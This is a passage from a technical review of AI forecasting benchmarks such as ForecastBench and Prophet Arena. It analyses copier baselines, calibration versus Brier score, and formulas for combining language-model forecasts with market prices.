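This argument holds even when the price is old. Events priced at 70% ten days ago may still happen 70% of the time, even if some of their prices have since risen to 90% and others have fallen to 40%. The old price has lower resolution because it lacks ten days of news. Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do better by looking up the current price.

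Copying also hides differences between models. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that saw the freeze value and by 0.036 a year among those that did not.

### The copier line

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses ForecastBench's public data as of 11 August 2026 to calculate the copier baseline, the score for repeating the market price unchanged.

The calculation starts from the institute's scoring rule, which adjusts for difficulty because entrants answer different questions. On the tournament leaderboard, the institute measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the due date. An entrant's adjusted score is therefore its Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and a negative score means the entrant beat the market.

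The institute then adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, C, and converts the result to a scale on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call this scale the Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

In August, C was 0.0769. A model that repeated the due-date price would get an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3. The prompts contain an older price, the freeze value. To find the index for repeating that price instead, Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the freeze value had a score of 0.0843. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to C lowers the index to 70.9.

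| Forecaster or rule | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | 76.6 | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Repeat the due-date price | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Repeat the freeze value | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Institute's own models, with freeze value | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Institute's own models, without it | 51.5 | 0.235 |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Cassi is a commercial system that searches for information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final forecast.

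The rows for the institute's own models bear most directly on revision. Dominus compared 30 pairs of runs on identical questions, one with the freeze value and one without. The run with the freeze value scored better in 29 of the 30 pairs, by a median of 15.7 points. But the typical run with the freeze value still had a Brier score about 0.017 worse than the copier line, which is the score a model would get by repeating the freeze value in its prompt.

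Dominus also tested 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions each, resampling each entrant's questions 2,000 times to measure the uncertainty. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better, Cassi by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354).

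The 442 were tested against the due-date price, which was not in any prompt, although Dominus describes them as worse than the price "they were handed". An entrant that copied the freeze value would be about 0.0076 worse than the due-date price and, with enough questions, would count as one of the 442. So probably fewer than 442 did worse than the price they saw. Cassi and the superforecasters probably did better against the freeze value than against the due-date price, perhaps beating it by 0.030 and 0.025 respectively. In the only count against the freeze value, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below 70.9, but that count uses published scores without a significance test.

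Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters are fair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as a reference group before the events happened, but not for Cassi, which drew attention because it already had a top score on the same leaderboard. Some of Cassi's lead may be luck, and new questions would be a better test.

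Several anonymous entrants near the top of the leaderboard also stay close to the market. One of them, red-lizard, had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus cautions that this does not prove copying. Half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so independent forecasters will often agree on those questions.

### The dispute over market scores

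In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. It also warned that many systems' uncertainty ranges overlap with the superforecasters' range, which fits parity better than a clear AI lead.

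Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had already criticised the benchmark in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compared showing models the market price to giving them the answer key, and suggested that other entrants might be looking up live prices. Its response to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, added that the institute had still not examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. It also objected that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series.

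The company cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. The system's explanations listed market trackers as a main source, and the newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

Copying the market price explains GPT-4.5's position but not Cassi's. Repeating even the due-date price scores only 72.3, so Cassi either improved on that price or was lucky. It might have combined prices from several markets, which Good Judgment would not count as independent forecasting but which would be a successful revision. The superforecasters did not work independently of the market either. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in the superforecasters' survey came with a freeze value, and one participant wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

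Good Judgment's other main objection is that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters did not work in teams, although Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through.

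According to Dominus, the institute uses the market price to measure difficulty because it wanted forecasters to rank above the market only if they outperformed it. In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. The institute told Dominus that the due-date price is the right standard for tournament entrants because they have tools. For baseline models, which have no tools, it estimates question difficulty from how all the models performed. It plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which would remove the ranking of models that forecast without the price.

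The index also changes when no forecast has changed. In April, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had fallen to 75.6, although their adjusted score was the same. The average difficulty C had risen by 37% as new questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same day. Cassi first passed the superforecasters on 29 June and led them 76.6 to 75.6 on 10 August.

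The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts. Results from a separate competition also suggest that the gap has nearly closed. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by a tiny margin that could easily be due to chance.

### From accuracy to calibration

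None of these scores shows whether the revised forecasts are calibrated. The institute's own models scored about 0.017 worse with the freeze value than they would have by copying it. If the freeze values were calibrated, that gap is the calibration error the models introduced plus any resolution they lost. If the models kept all the resolution, their probabilities were typically miscalibrated by 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.017). The calibration error was smaller if they lost resolution and larger if they added useful information.

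In Dominus's results, entrants did worst relative to the market when the price was close to 0% or 100%. Models that pull extreme prices towards the middle would produce this pattern. For example, raising a correct 2% to 15% adds 0.017 to the Brier score on average. If the model does this to every 2% price, the whole increase is calibration error. But the analysis does not separate entrants that saw the price from those that did not.

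Cassi's score doesn't show whether it was calibrated either. If the due-date prices were calibrated, beating them by 0.022 means Cassi added at least that much resolution. Its forecasts could still have been overconfident, as in the earlier example of the overstated split. If the prices were not calibrated, part of the gain could have come from correcting them.

The calibration of the freeze values is also unknown. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about one million questions on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. That result may not carry over to ForecastBench's sample, because its organisers select actively traded questions and balance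 them across topics.

The benchmark's public data would allow a direct test. Each of the 3,175 questions in Dominus's comparison has a freeze value, a due-date price and an outcome, and the institute publishes the models' forecasts. An analyst could compare the calibration of the freeze values with that of each model's revisions on the same questions.

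## Models shown prices and news in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, a benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere, measures calibration, which ForecastBench does not. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the team's paper on the first full results, reports the calibration of both the models' forecasts and the market prices the models saw. Most of the models were better calibrated than the market but had worse Brier scores.

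### How the benchmark works

The questions come from Kalshi. Each "event" has one or more yes-or-no contracts. For example, the event of who will win a basketball championship could have one contract for each team. The benchmark adds 20 events a day, favouring popular ones. The main results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 contracts, or about 53 per event. Sports make up 76% of the events, politics 7% and entertainment 8%.

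Every model receives the same material. A search program built on GPT-4o finds ten recent sources and summarises each in about three sentences. The prompt also includes each contract's last traded price, with a note that prices reflect traders' beliefs and private information. It contains a warning not to rely on market data alone and a request for a well-calibrated prediction. The warning may push models away from the price.

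The wording of such instructions can affect calibration. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on contracts that pay out if a certain word comes up in a company's earnings call. Presenting the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate made the models' forecasts better calibrated, particularly when the price was in the middle of the range. This improvement does not show that the forecasts were better calibrated than the prices, and earnings calls are a narrow subject.

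Prophet Arena's models forecast each event several times. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the event's close, so forecasts become more frequent towards the end. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the outcome was still far off. Near the end the market did better, because traders reacted to breaking news faster than the models. Prophet Arena therefore left out forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolved.

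### Calibration and Brier scores

The team tested 23 model configurations, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. The table shows the five configurations the team highlights, the one with the lowest ECE, the one with the highest ECE, and the market.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | 0.042 |
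| o3 (lowest ECE) | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (highest ECE) | 0.303 | 0.165 |

Eighteen of the 23 configurations had a lower ECE than the market. But only two, both versions of GPT-5, ranked above the market on the Brier score, and one of those tied with it to three decimal places. So 16 configurations were better calibrated than the market but less accurate. This may explain why one version of the paper's ICLR abstract stresses the models' small calibration errors, while the other concludes that many models struggle to match the market.

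Decomposing the Brier score shows roughly how much calibration and resolution each contributed to the models' differences from the market. The squared calibration error cannot be smaller than the square of the ECE, which is 0.0048 for the market and 0.0018 for GPT-5. If the true values are near these minimums, better calibration would account for GPT-5's entire 0.003 lead over the market in Brier score, and its resolution would match that of the prices. Claude Sonnet 4 would have gained about 0.003 from better calibration but lost about 0.010 in resolution, and Llama-4-Scout would have lost about 0.033 in resolution.

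GPT-5's lead is therefore not evidence that it had information the traders lacked. A fixed correction that removed the market's calibration error would improve the market's Brier score by at least 0.0048, to about 0.182, which is better than GPT-5's score. But an analyst would have to learn the correction from earlier events and might not recover the whole gain.

These estimates are also rough because the appendix defines ECE over individual contracts, whereas the Brier score gives every event equal weight. An event with 50 contracts therefore counts 50 times as much in the ECE as an event with one. Many contracts in large events are probably long shots, such as weak teams in a championship, and a forecaster can be well calibrated on them by giving each a probability near zero. The paper also reports no uncertainty ranges for ECE.

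GPT-5's lead may not last either. On an earlier set of 816 events, with forecasts up to 10 September 2025, it scored 0.179 and the market scored 0.188. If the larger set contains those events, GPT-5 must have scored about 0.191 on the 551 added later, against about 0.186 for the market. GPT-5's lead also depends on the mix of subjects. It was larger when the team selected 152 of the earlier events so that sports made up only a quarter, with GPT-5 scoring 0.128 and the market 0.149. The team did not report ECE for these subsets, so the larger lead could come from better calibration, more resolution or both.

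### How a revision can improve one score and worsen the other

Suppose a source gives a probability of 0.90 to 100 events, of which 80 happen, and 0.10 to another 100, of which 20 happen. The source is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.170.

A model reads the news and moves all the forecasts towards 50%. It also misreads some stories and so puts ten events from each group into the other. The higher group now has 90 events that happen 80% of the time and ten that happen 20% of the time, so 74 of the 100 happen. If the model gives this group 0.74 and the lower group 0.26, it is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.192, worse than the source's. Better calibration improved the score by 0.010, but mixing up the events worsened it by 0.032 by reducing resolution.

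Some users might still prefer the calibrated forecast. The Prophet Arena paper gives the example of a gambler who can bet on either side of an event at a price of 0.50. One forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is nearly always right. Another states either 0% or 67% and is perfectly calibrated, but has a much worse Brier score. A gambler who trusts the first forecaster bets everything each time and loses it all at the first mistake. A gambler who trusts the second keeps some money back whenever the forecast is 67%.

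The danger in this example comes from claiming certainty. If the first forecaster is wrong 1% of the time, forecasts of 1% and 99% would be calibrated and far more informative than the second forecaster's. The example is a good reason to avoid unjustified forecasts of 0% and 100%, but it doesn't show that an ECE of 0.041 instead of 0.069 is worth a worse Brier score.

### Prices and news tested separately

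Every model saw both prices and news, so the main results cannot show how the models used the prices. The team therefore ran a smaller test on 100 randomly chosen events. Models forecast with prices and news, with prices alone, with news alone, and with neither.

Models' average Brier scores were best when they were shown both prices and news, and worst when they were shown neither. With prices alone, scores were only slightly worse than with both, but they varied more from model to model. The team concludes that news makes forecasts more consistent even when a price is available. The benefit appeared larger for politics than for sports or entertainment.

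This test did not measure calibration, although the team calculated ECE on the same 100 events for an experiment on prompt wording. That experiment also shows that ECE can be unstable on a sample this small. GPT-5 and Grok 4 have nearly the same ECE over the full set (0.042 and 0.043), but on the 100 events GPT-5's was 0.020 and Grok 4's was 0.117.

The team compared the four conditions with one another but not with the score for repeating the price. The results therefore show that prices helped the models, but not whether the models improved on the prices. Comparing the prices-only condition with that score would have been especially useful. The models had little other information there, so any large departure from the price would have had to come from background knowledge or a habit such as caution.

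For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, the prices were about 74% for a Madrid win, 15% for a draw and 14% for an Al Hilal win. GPT-4o lowered Madrid's probability to 70% and raised the draw to 20%, citing Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same articles and raised Madrid's probability to 79%, citing an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. Newspapers had already reported these facts, so traders had probably taken them into account, and both models may have counted them twice.

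The quality of the news varied as well. In July 2025 the team asked models to predict the price of Bitcoin on two dates five days apart. News improved the forecasts on one date and worsened them on the other, although the paper is inconsistent about which was which. For the earlier date, the search program returned pages from automated price-prediction sites and an article about whether Bitcoin could rise above $70,000, while another source in the same list gave a price of $107,024.

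### Whether the models were too cautious

The team plotted models' probabilities against the market's and concluded that models are more conservative than traders. Llama-4-Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market price was close to it. Claude Sonnet 4 also rarely did, though its probabilities were sometimes slightly above the price when the price was between 50% and 60%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the prices more closely.

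However, the plots include only contracts that resolved "yes". For those contracts a higher probability is always better, so any model that gives a lower probability than the market looks wrong. A fair comparison would also include contracts that resolved "no", where a lower probability is better.

Suppose the market gives 0.90 to each of 100 events and a model lowers them all to 0.80. If the market is calibrated, 90 of the events happen, and the model's change worsens the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.10. If the market is overconfident and only 80 happen, the same change improves the score from 0.17 to 0.16. A plot of only the events that happened shows the model's probabilities 0.10 below the market's price in both cases.

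The selection of contracts probably did not create the gap between models and market. The plot includes only events that later happened, and a model with useful information of its own would tend to go above the market price for those events. Selection should therefore have raised the models' probabilities relative to the market's, but they were mostly lower. A lower probability is more cautious only when the price is above 50%. A model that lowers a price of 30% to 20% is more confident than the market that the event won't happen. Without data on events that did not happen, one cannot tell whether the models moved prices towards 50% or just gave lower probabilities of "yes" in general.

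In an experiment on prompt wording, the team asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes" and combined the two answers. This lowered ECE for four of the five, which the team interprets as a sign that models tend to overrate "yes". If models overrate "yes" and still give it a lower probability than the market does, the market may have overrated it even more.

### Whether the prices were calibrated

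The models' caution was a useful correction if the market prices were overconfident, but a mistake if they were calibrated. The market's ECE of 0.069 suggests that the prices were not well calibrated, but ECE does not show the direction of the error. The paper includes reliability diagrams, which plot stated probabilities against observed frequencies, for the best- and worst-calibrated models but not for the market. The diagram for o3, the best-calibrated model, shows that it often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90% and was almost always right when it did, so a model could be well calibrated on this benchmark without avoiding extreme forecasts.

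A betting simulation gives indirect evidence about whether the prices were calibrated. It spent one dollar on each contract, on whichever side the forecaster considered the better value. The market baseline uses the price as its forecast, so its bets reflect no other information. If the prices were calibrated and traders could buy at exactly those prices, the baseline would get back a dollar on average. It got back 90 cents (95% interval 86 to 94). One explanation is that long shots were overpriced, and they weigh heavily in the average because a dollar buys more of those contracts. Another is that fees and the gap between buying and selling prices made contracts cost more than the probability implied by the market. The football prices above add up to 103%, so at least one of them was too high.

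Some prices may also have been out of date, because the last trade in a quiet contract could be from the previous day. Prophet Arena uses popular events, which makes thin trading less likely, but a popular championship can still include contracts on obscure teams that hardly anyone trades. The appendix does not report how old the last trades were or how much trading each contract had. It also does not specify whether the market baseline used the last price shown to the models or a figure calculated from current offers.

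Larger studies of Kalshi suggest that the calibration of its prices depends on timing and subject. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million trades on the winners of sports matches. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but became much less so near its end. Since most of Prophet Arena's events are about sports, its earlier prices may have been well calibrated and its later ones poorly calibrated. Leaving out the last three hours may have removed some of the worst prices, but the schedule still puts many forecasts close to the end.

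*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi with Polymarket and warns that combining subjects can hide large differences in calibration. It finds that prices in Kalshi's political markets are "compressed", meaning too close to 50%, especially in larger trades. A cautious model that moved these prices further toward 50% would make them worse. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect heavily traded Polymarket prices to be close to calibrated, and expect a good forecaster to beat them by only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score.

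The evidence fits overconfident prices better than calibrated ones, at least for part of the sample. Most models had a lower ECE than the market, and many were more cautious at high prices. But caution did not always explain the lower ECE, and Llama-4-Scout's caution came with a large loss of resolution. A direct test would compare prices and forecasts with outcomes on all the contracts, separately for each subject and each length of time before the event.

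### Results with newer models

The models in the main table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since joined the leaderboard. Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, reports that its Foresight V3 ranked first by Brier score in March 2026, ahead of models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (*how we built the number 1 ai forecaster*). The company trained Foresight V3 on questions generated from old news articles and rewarded probabilities that scored well against what later happened. Such training should encourage calibration, but the company gives no calibration figures for the leaderboard and does not compare its model with the market.

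Li (2025) explains in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* that Prophet Arena ranks models by Brier score by default, without involving the market. It measures performance against the market separately, through simulated betting returns.

Those returns are a poor guide to calibration. A follow-up paper, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), shows that a bettor can profit from a forecast that is less accurate than the market price. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, the market price is 50% and a model forecasts 90%. The price is off by 10 points and the model by 30, but a bettor who follows the model buys an underpriced contract and so profits on average.

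They derive a betting rule for which, leaving aside trading costs,

expected profit = improvement in expected score + distance between forecast and price

For the Brier score, the distance is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and the rule is to buy twice the difference in contracts. In the example, the model's Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's and the squared distance is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. Buying 0.8 contracts at 50 cents when each is worth 60 cents gives the same profit.

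Gu and colleagues note that every AI agent on trading leaderboards had lost money, although several had better forecasting scores than the market. They attribute the losses partly to common betting rules that waste a forecaster's advantage. In their own experiments on thousands of AI forecasts, a few agents made a profit despite being less accurate than the market. Anyone using those agents' probabilities to plan for an event, rather than to trade on it, would have done better with the market price.

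## Mixing a calibrated and an uncalibrated forecast by formula

In ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, the model's answer was the final forecast, so the market price's influence depended on the model. An analyst can instead combine the price and the model's forecast by formula. The simplest formula is a linear pool, a weighted average of the two. Averaging often improves accuracy, but it does not preserve calibration.

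### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated

*Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) shows that when experts each give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as a cost, averaging well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) gives the corresponding theorem for events, which states that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera published related work on events in 1995.

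A short calculation shows why the theorem holds. Let A and B be two calibrated forecasts, let Q be their average with weight w on A, and let D be the mean squared difference between A and B. Y is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

average of Q × (Y − Q) = w(1 − w)D

If Q were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is zero only if A and B always agree or one of them has no weight. Otherwise it is positive, which means the average is underconfident. On the whole, events happen more often than forecast when the average is high and less often than forecast when it is low.

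Suppose two calibrated sources each give a probability of 0.8 to half of all events and 0.2 to the other half. Half of the events happen, so the prior odds are even. Suppose also that the sources have independent evidence, meaning that among events with the same outcome, knowing one source's forecast doesn't help predict the other's.

| Forecasts | Share of events | Average forecast | Share that happens |
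|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| One 0.8, the other 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

The 94% comes from multiplying odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so starting from even odds, each source's evidence multiplies the odds by 4. The result is 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, while averaging the two probabilities gives 0.8.

The average is still more accurate than either source. Each source has a Brier score of 0.160, the average scores 0.131, and the correct probabilities score 0.118. Averaging improved resolution by 0.042 but added 0.014 of calibration error. The theorem is therefore a reason to recalibrate an average, as Ranjan and Gneiting recommend, rather than to avoid averaging. When two calibrated forecasts rarely differ by more than a few percentage points, D is tiny, and a test on a few hundred events would not detect the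 calibration error.

The theorem covers only calibrated sources, and averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident ones. If the two sources in the example gave 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, each would have an ECE of 0.10. Their average would have an ECE of 0.03, because it would be correct at 0.5 when they disagree and close to the correct probability when they agree. Hora found the same effect in data from experts. Calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts averaged rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that.

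Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, looked for such gains among language models. They formed 1,121 pairs from 70 model configurations with forecasts in ForecastBench. For each pair, they learned the two models' weights on half of the questions and tested the weighted combination on the other half. They compared it with the most accurate single model in the same group, which was always more accurate than either member of the pair. The combination's ECE was at least as good as the best model's for 69% of the pairs, and its Brier score was at least as good for 28%. A simple average matched the best model's Brier score for only 6%.

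The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct probabilities that were too high or too low overall. The best single model had no such correction in the main comparison, but Peng and colleagues concluded from a control test that recalibrating individual models does not generally explain the gains. Their random split may also overstate the benefit of the learned weights, because it could put some of ForecastBench's questions about a pair of events in the training half and others about the same pair in the test half.

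### Extremising and Platt scaling

The answer of 0.94 is right only if the sources have independent evidence. If both say 0.8 because they read the same poll, the poll should count only once, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and 0.8 is correct. If they share only some of their evidence, the right answer is usually between 0.8 and 0.94. A forecaster cannot tell from the two probabilities alone how much evidence the sources share. A language model and the traders in a market probably share much of theirs.

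The combined probability also depends on the starting odds. If only 20% of such events happen, a source needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 16 to reach 0.8. Two independent sources that both give 0.8 would then justify a probability of 0.98.

Extremising moves a forecast away from 50% to correct for excessive caution. The usual method works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%:

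log-odds of new forecast = a × log-odds of old forecast

A factor a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. Platt scaling adds a constant b, which shifts every forecast up or down:

log-odds of new forecast = a × log-odds of old forecast + b

Extremising is therefore Platt scaling with b = 0, a connection that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, derive.

In the example with two sources at 0.8, the right factor is 2 if their evidence is independent, which raises the average to 0.94, and 1 if they share all their evidence, which leaves the average at 0.8. Some forecasting systems use a fixed factor of the square root of 3, about 1.73, which gives 0.92 and is correct only for one degree of overlap. Applying that factor to a single calibrated forecast of 0.8 makes the forecast almost 12 points too high and adds 0.014 to the Brier score.

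The review by Peng and colleagues credits Baron and colleagues (2014) with two reasons for extremising a combined forecast: forecasters may hold different pieces of evidence, as in the example, and individual forecasters may give probabilities too close to 0.5. Alur and colleagues argue that language models do the latter, perhaps because of their post-training, and might give 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85. Multiplying the log-odds by the square root of 3 would raise that 0.6 only to 0.67, and reaching 0.85 would take a factor of 4.3. The five models on KalshiBench, however, were overconfident, so extremising would probably have made their calibration worse.

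Extremising by a fixed factor can also reduce accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a factor of the square root of 3 on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, using ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for related questions also became less consistent. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, the squared error in the sum of their probabilities rose by 28%. For example, if three outcomes each have a probability of one third, extremising each separately by this factor lowers all three to 0.23, so they no longer add up to 1.

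Fitting a and b to past outcomes avoids having to guess them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that does this, with an optional extra shift for each source of questions. Its test left out one forecast at a time, but forecasts of the same question on other dates could remain in the training data, so the paper warns that the measured improvement may be overstated.

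### Using a model's error rates instead of its stated probability

Extremising assumes that the combined probability is informative but too close to 50%. When one source is calibrated and the other is not, the uncalibrated probability may not be very informative. For example, events that a model rates at 90% might happen only 60% of the time. An analyst can instead use only which outcome the model rates as more likely, together with the model's past error rates.

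Suppose that a calibrated market gives an event 0.8. A language model that has not seen the price says "up" or "down", meaning that the event will or will not happen. In the past, the model said "up" for 70% of events that happened and for 40% of those that did not. "Up" is therefore 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as common among events that happen, so it multiplies the odds by 1.75:

4 × 1.75 = 7, or a probability of 0.875

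"Down" is half as common among events that happen (0.3/0.6), so it halves the odds:

4 × 0.5 = 2, or a probability of 0.667

Counting events confirms the result. Of 100 events priced at 0.8, 80 happen, and the model outputs "up" for 56 of them. It also outputs "up" for 8 of the 20 that do not happen. Of the 64 events with "up", 56 happen, which is 87.5%. Of the 36 with "down", 24 happen, which is 66.7%. The revised forecasts are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.150, against 0.160 for the price alone, so the model's answers improve the forecast even though they are often wrong.

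Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) developed this method for image recognition in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. A computer classifier supplied probabilities and a person supplied only a label. The researchers first recalibrated the classifier, then adjusted its probabilities using the person's error rates. With one classifier, the computer mislabelled 6.1% of images, the person 4.6% and the combination 2.9%. Ten labelled images were enough to fit the method. Across four classifiers, the recalibrated probabilities had ECEs between 0.018 and 0.030, and combining them with the person's labels lowered the ECEs to about 0.013. On a noisier set of images, the combined probabilities needed further recalibration.

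The method assumes that the two sources are independent once the outcome is known. Among events that happen, the model must output "up" equally often whether the price is 0.8 or 0.3, and the same must hold among events that do not happen. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their image data, but a model given the price would clearly violate the assumption. Suppose that a calibrated market's prices are always 0.8 or 0.2, half of the events happen, and the model outputs "up" whenever the price is 0.8. The model is right 80% of the time, so the formula raises 0.8 to 0.94, even though the model has only repeated the price and 0.8 was correct.

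An analyst can avoid the assumption by measuring the error rates separately for each range of prices, but this requires much more data. Even one pair of error rates is uncertain in a small sample. If the 70% and 40% came from 100 events of each kind, the 95% interval for the revised 0.875 would run from about 0.84 to 0.90.

### Mixing a market price with the model's revision of it

*Forecasting Future Language*, the 2026 study of contracts on words in earnings calls, tested both a prompt for revising prices and a formula for limiting the revision. Its 856 Kalshi contracts covered 70 calls by 50 companies between April and December 2025, and Kalshi settled them using the official transcripts. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts from information available seven days before each call, including the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items.

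In one version, the prompt included the market price as one more piece of information. In another, called market-conditioned prompting (MCP), it told the model to treat the price as a baseline, evaluate it against the documents and then revise it. The team then mixed the MCP forecast with the original price:

MixMCP forecast = 0.7 × price + 0.3 × MCP forecast

For example, if the price is 45% and the MCP forecast is 80%, the mixed forecast is 55.5%.

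| Forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.1402 | 0.0651 |
| GPT-5.1, no documents or price | 0.2635 | 0.1993 |
| GPT-5.1, documents only | 0.1991 | 0.0928 |
| GPT-5.1, documents and price | 0.1674 | 0.0705 |
| GPT-5.1, documents and price as a baseline (MCP) | 0.1470 | 0.0514 |
| MixMCP | 0.1392 | 0.0666 |

The wording of the prompt greatly affected GPT-5.1's score. The model scored 0.027 worse than it would have by copying the price when the prompt presented the price as ordinary information, but only 0.007 worse when the prompt presented it as a baseline.

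The MCP forecasts had a lower ECE than the market but a worse Brier score, as most models did on Prophet Arena. If the squared calibration errors are near the minimums that the ECEs imply, better calibration improved MCP's Brier score by about 0.002 relative to the market's, and lower resolution worsened it by about 0.008. MixMCP had the best Brier score, but its ECE was slightly higher than the market's and clearly higher than MCP's.

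Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance on 856 contracts in ten bins, so the difference of 0.0015 between MixMCP and the market means little. The market's ECE of 0.065 is about twice that, so its prices were probably not calibrated. MixMCP's lead of 0.0010 in Brier score is about as large as its standard error, even if every contract is treated as independent. Contracts on the same call are probably related, which makes the lead even less certain. One sentence in the paper gives the market's Brier score as 0.1441, which would make the lead five times as large, but the tables all give 0.1402.

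The team chose the weight of 0.7 on a held-out part of the data and found similar results for weights between 0.6 and 0.8. The reported results seem to include all 856 contracts, and so perhaps also those used to choose the weight. A simple identity shows why the exact weight mattered little. For any two forecasts, calibrated or not,

Brier score of the mix = weighted average of the two Brier scores − w(1 − w)D

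The weighted average of the market's and MCP's scores is 0.1422, and MixMCP scored 0.0030 less. D is therefore about 0.0145, which means that MCP typically moved the price by 12 points. The identity also gives the best weight for the model:

best weight = 1/2 − (model's Brier score − market's Brier score) / 2D

In this study, the best weight for the model was about 0.27, and any weight up to about 0.53 would have made the mix more accurate than the price alone on the same contracts. Two equally accurate forecasts should each get half of the weight. A less accurate model should still get some weight if D is larger than the gap between the two scores.

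The formula gives the weight that minimises the Brier score, not the calibration error, so the resulting mix can still be too cautious. It would then need to be recalibrated on other events.

Mixing the price with an MCP forecast also uses the price twice, because the model has already moved towards it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four older open models on 4,974 questions, each with an existing forecast from a source such as a market, crowd or statistical model. The models answered once without seeing the source's forecast and once after seeing it. Seeing it made the models more accurate on their own but less useful in a mix. The largest possible improvement in Brier score from mixing fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007, and the average disagreement between model and source fell from 13 points to 7.

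Mixing the price with forecasts that GPT-5.1 made without seeing it might therefore have worked better than MixMCP. But those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1991, so they would have helped only if they typically differed from the price by more than 24 percentage points.

### Where a model deserves more weight

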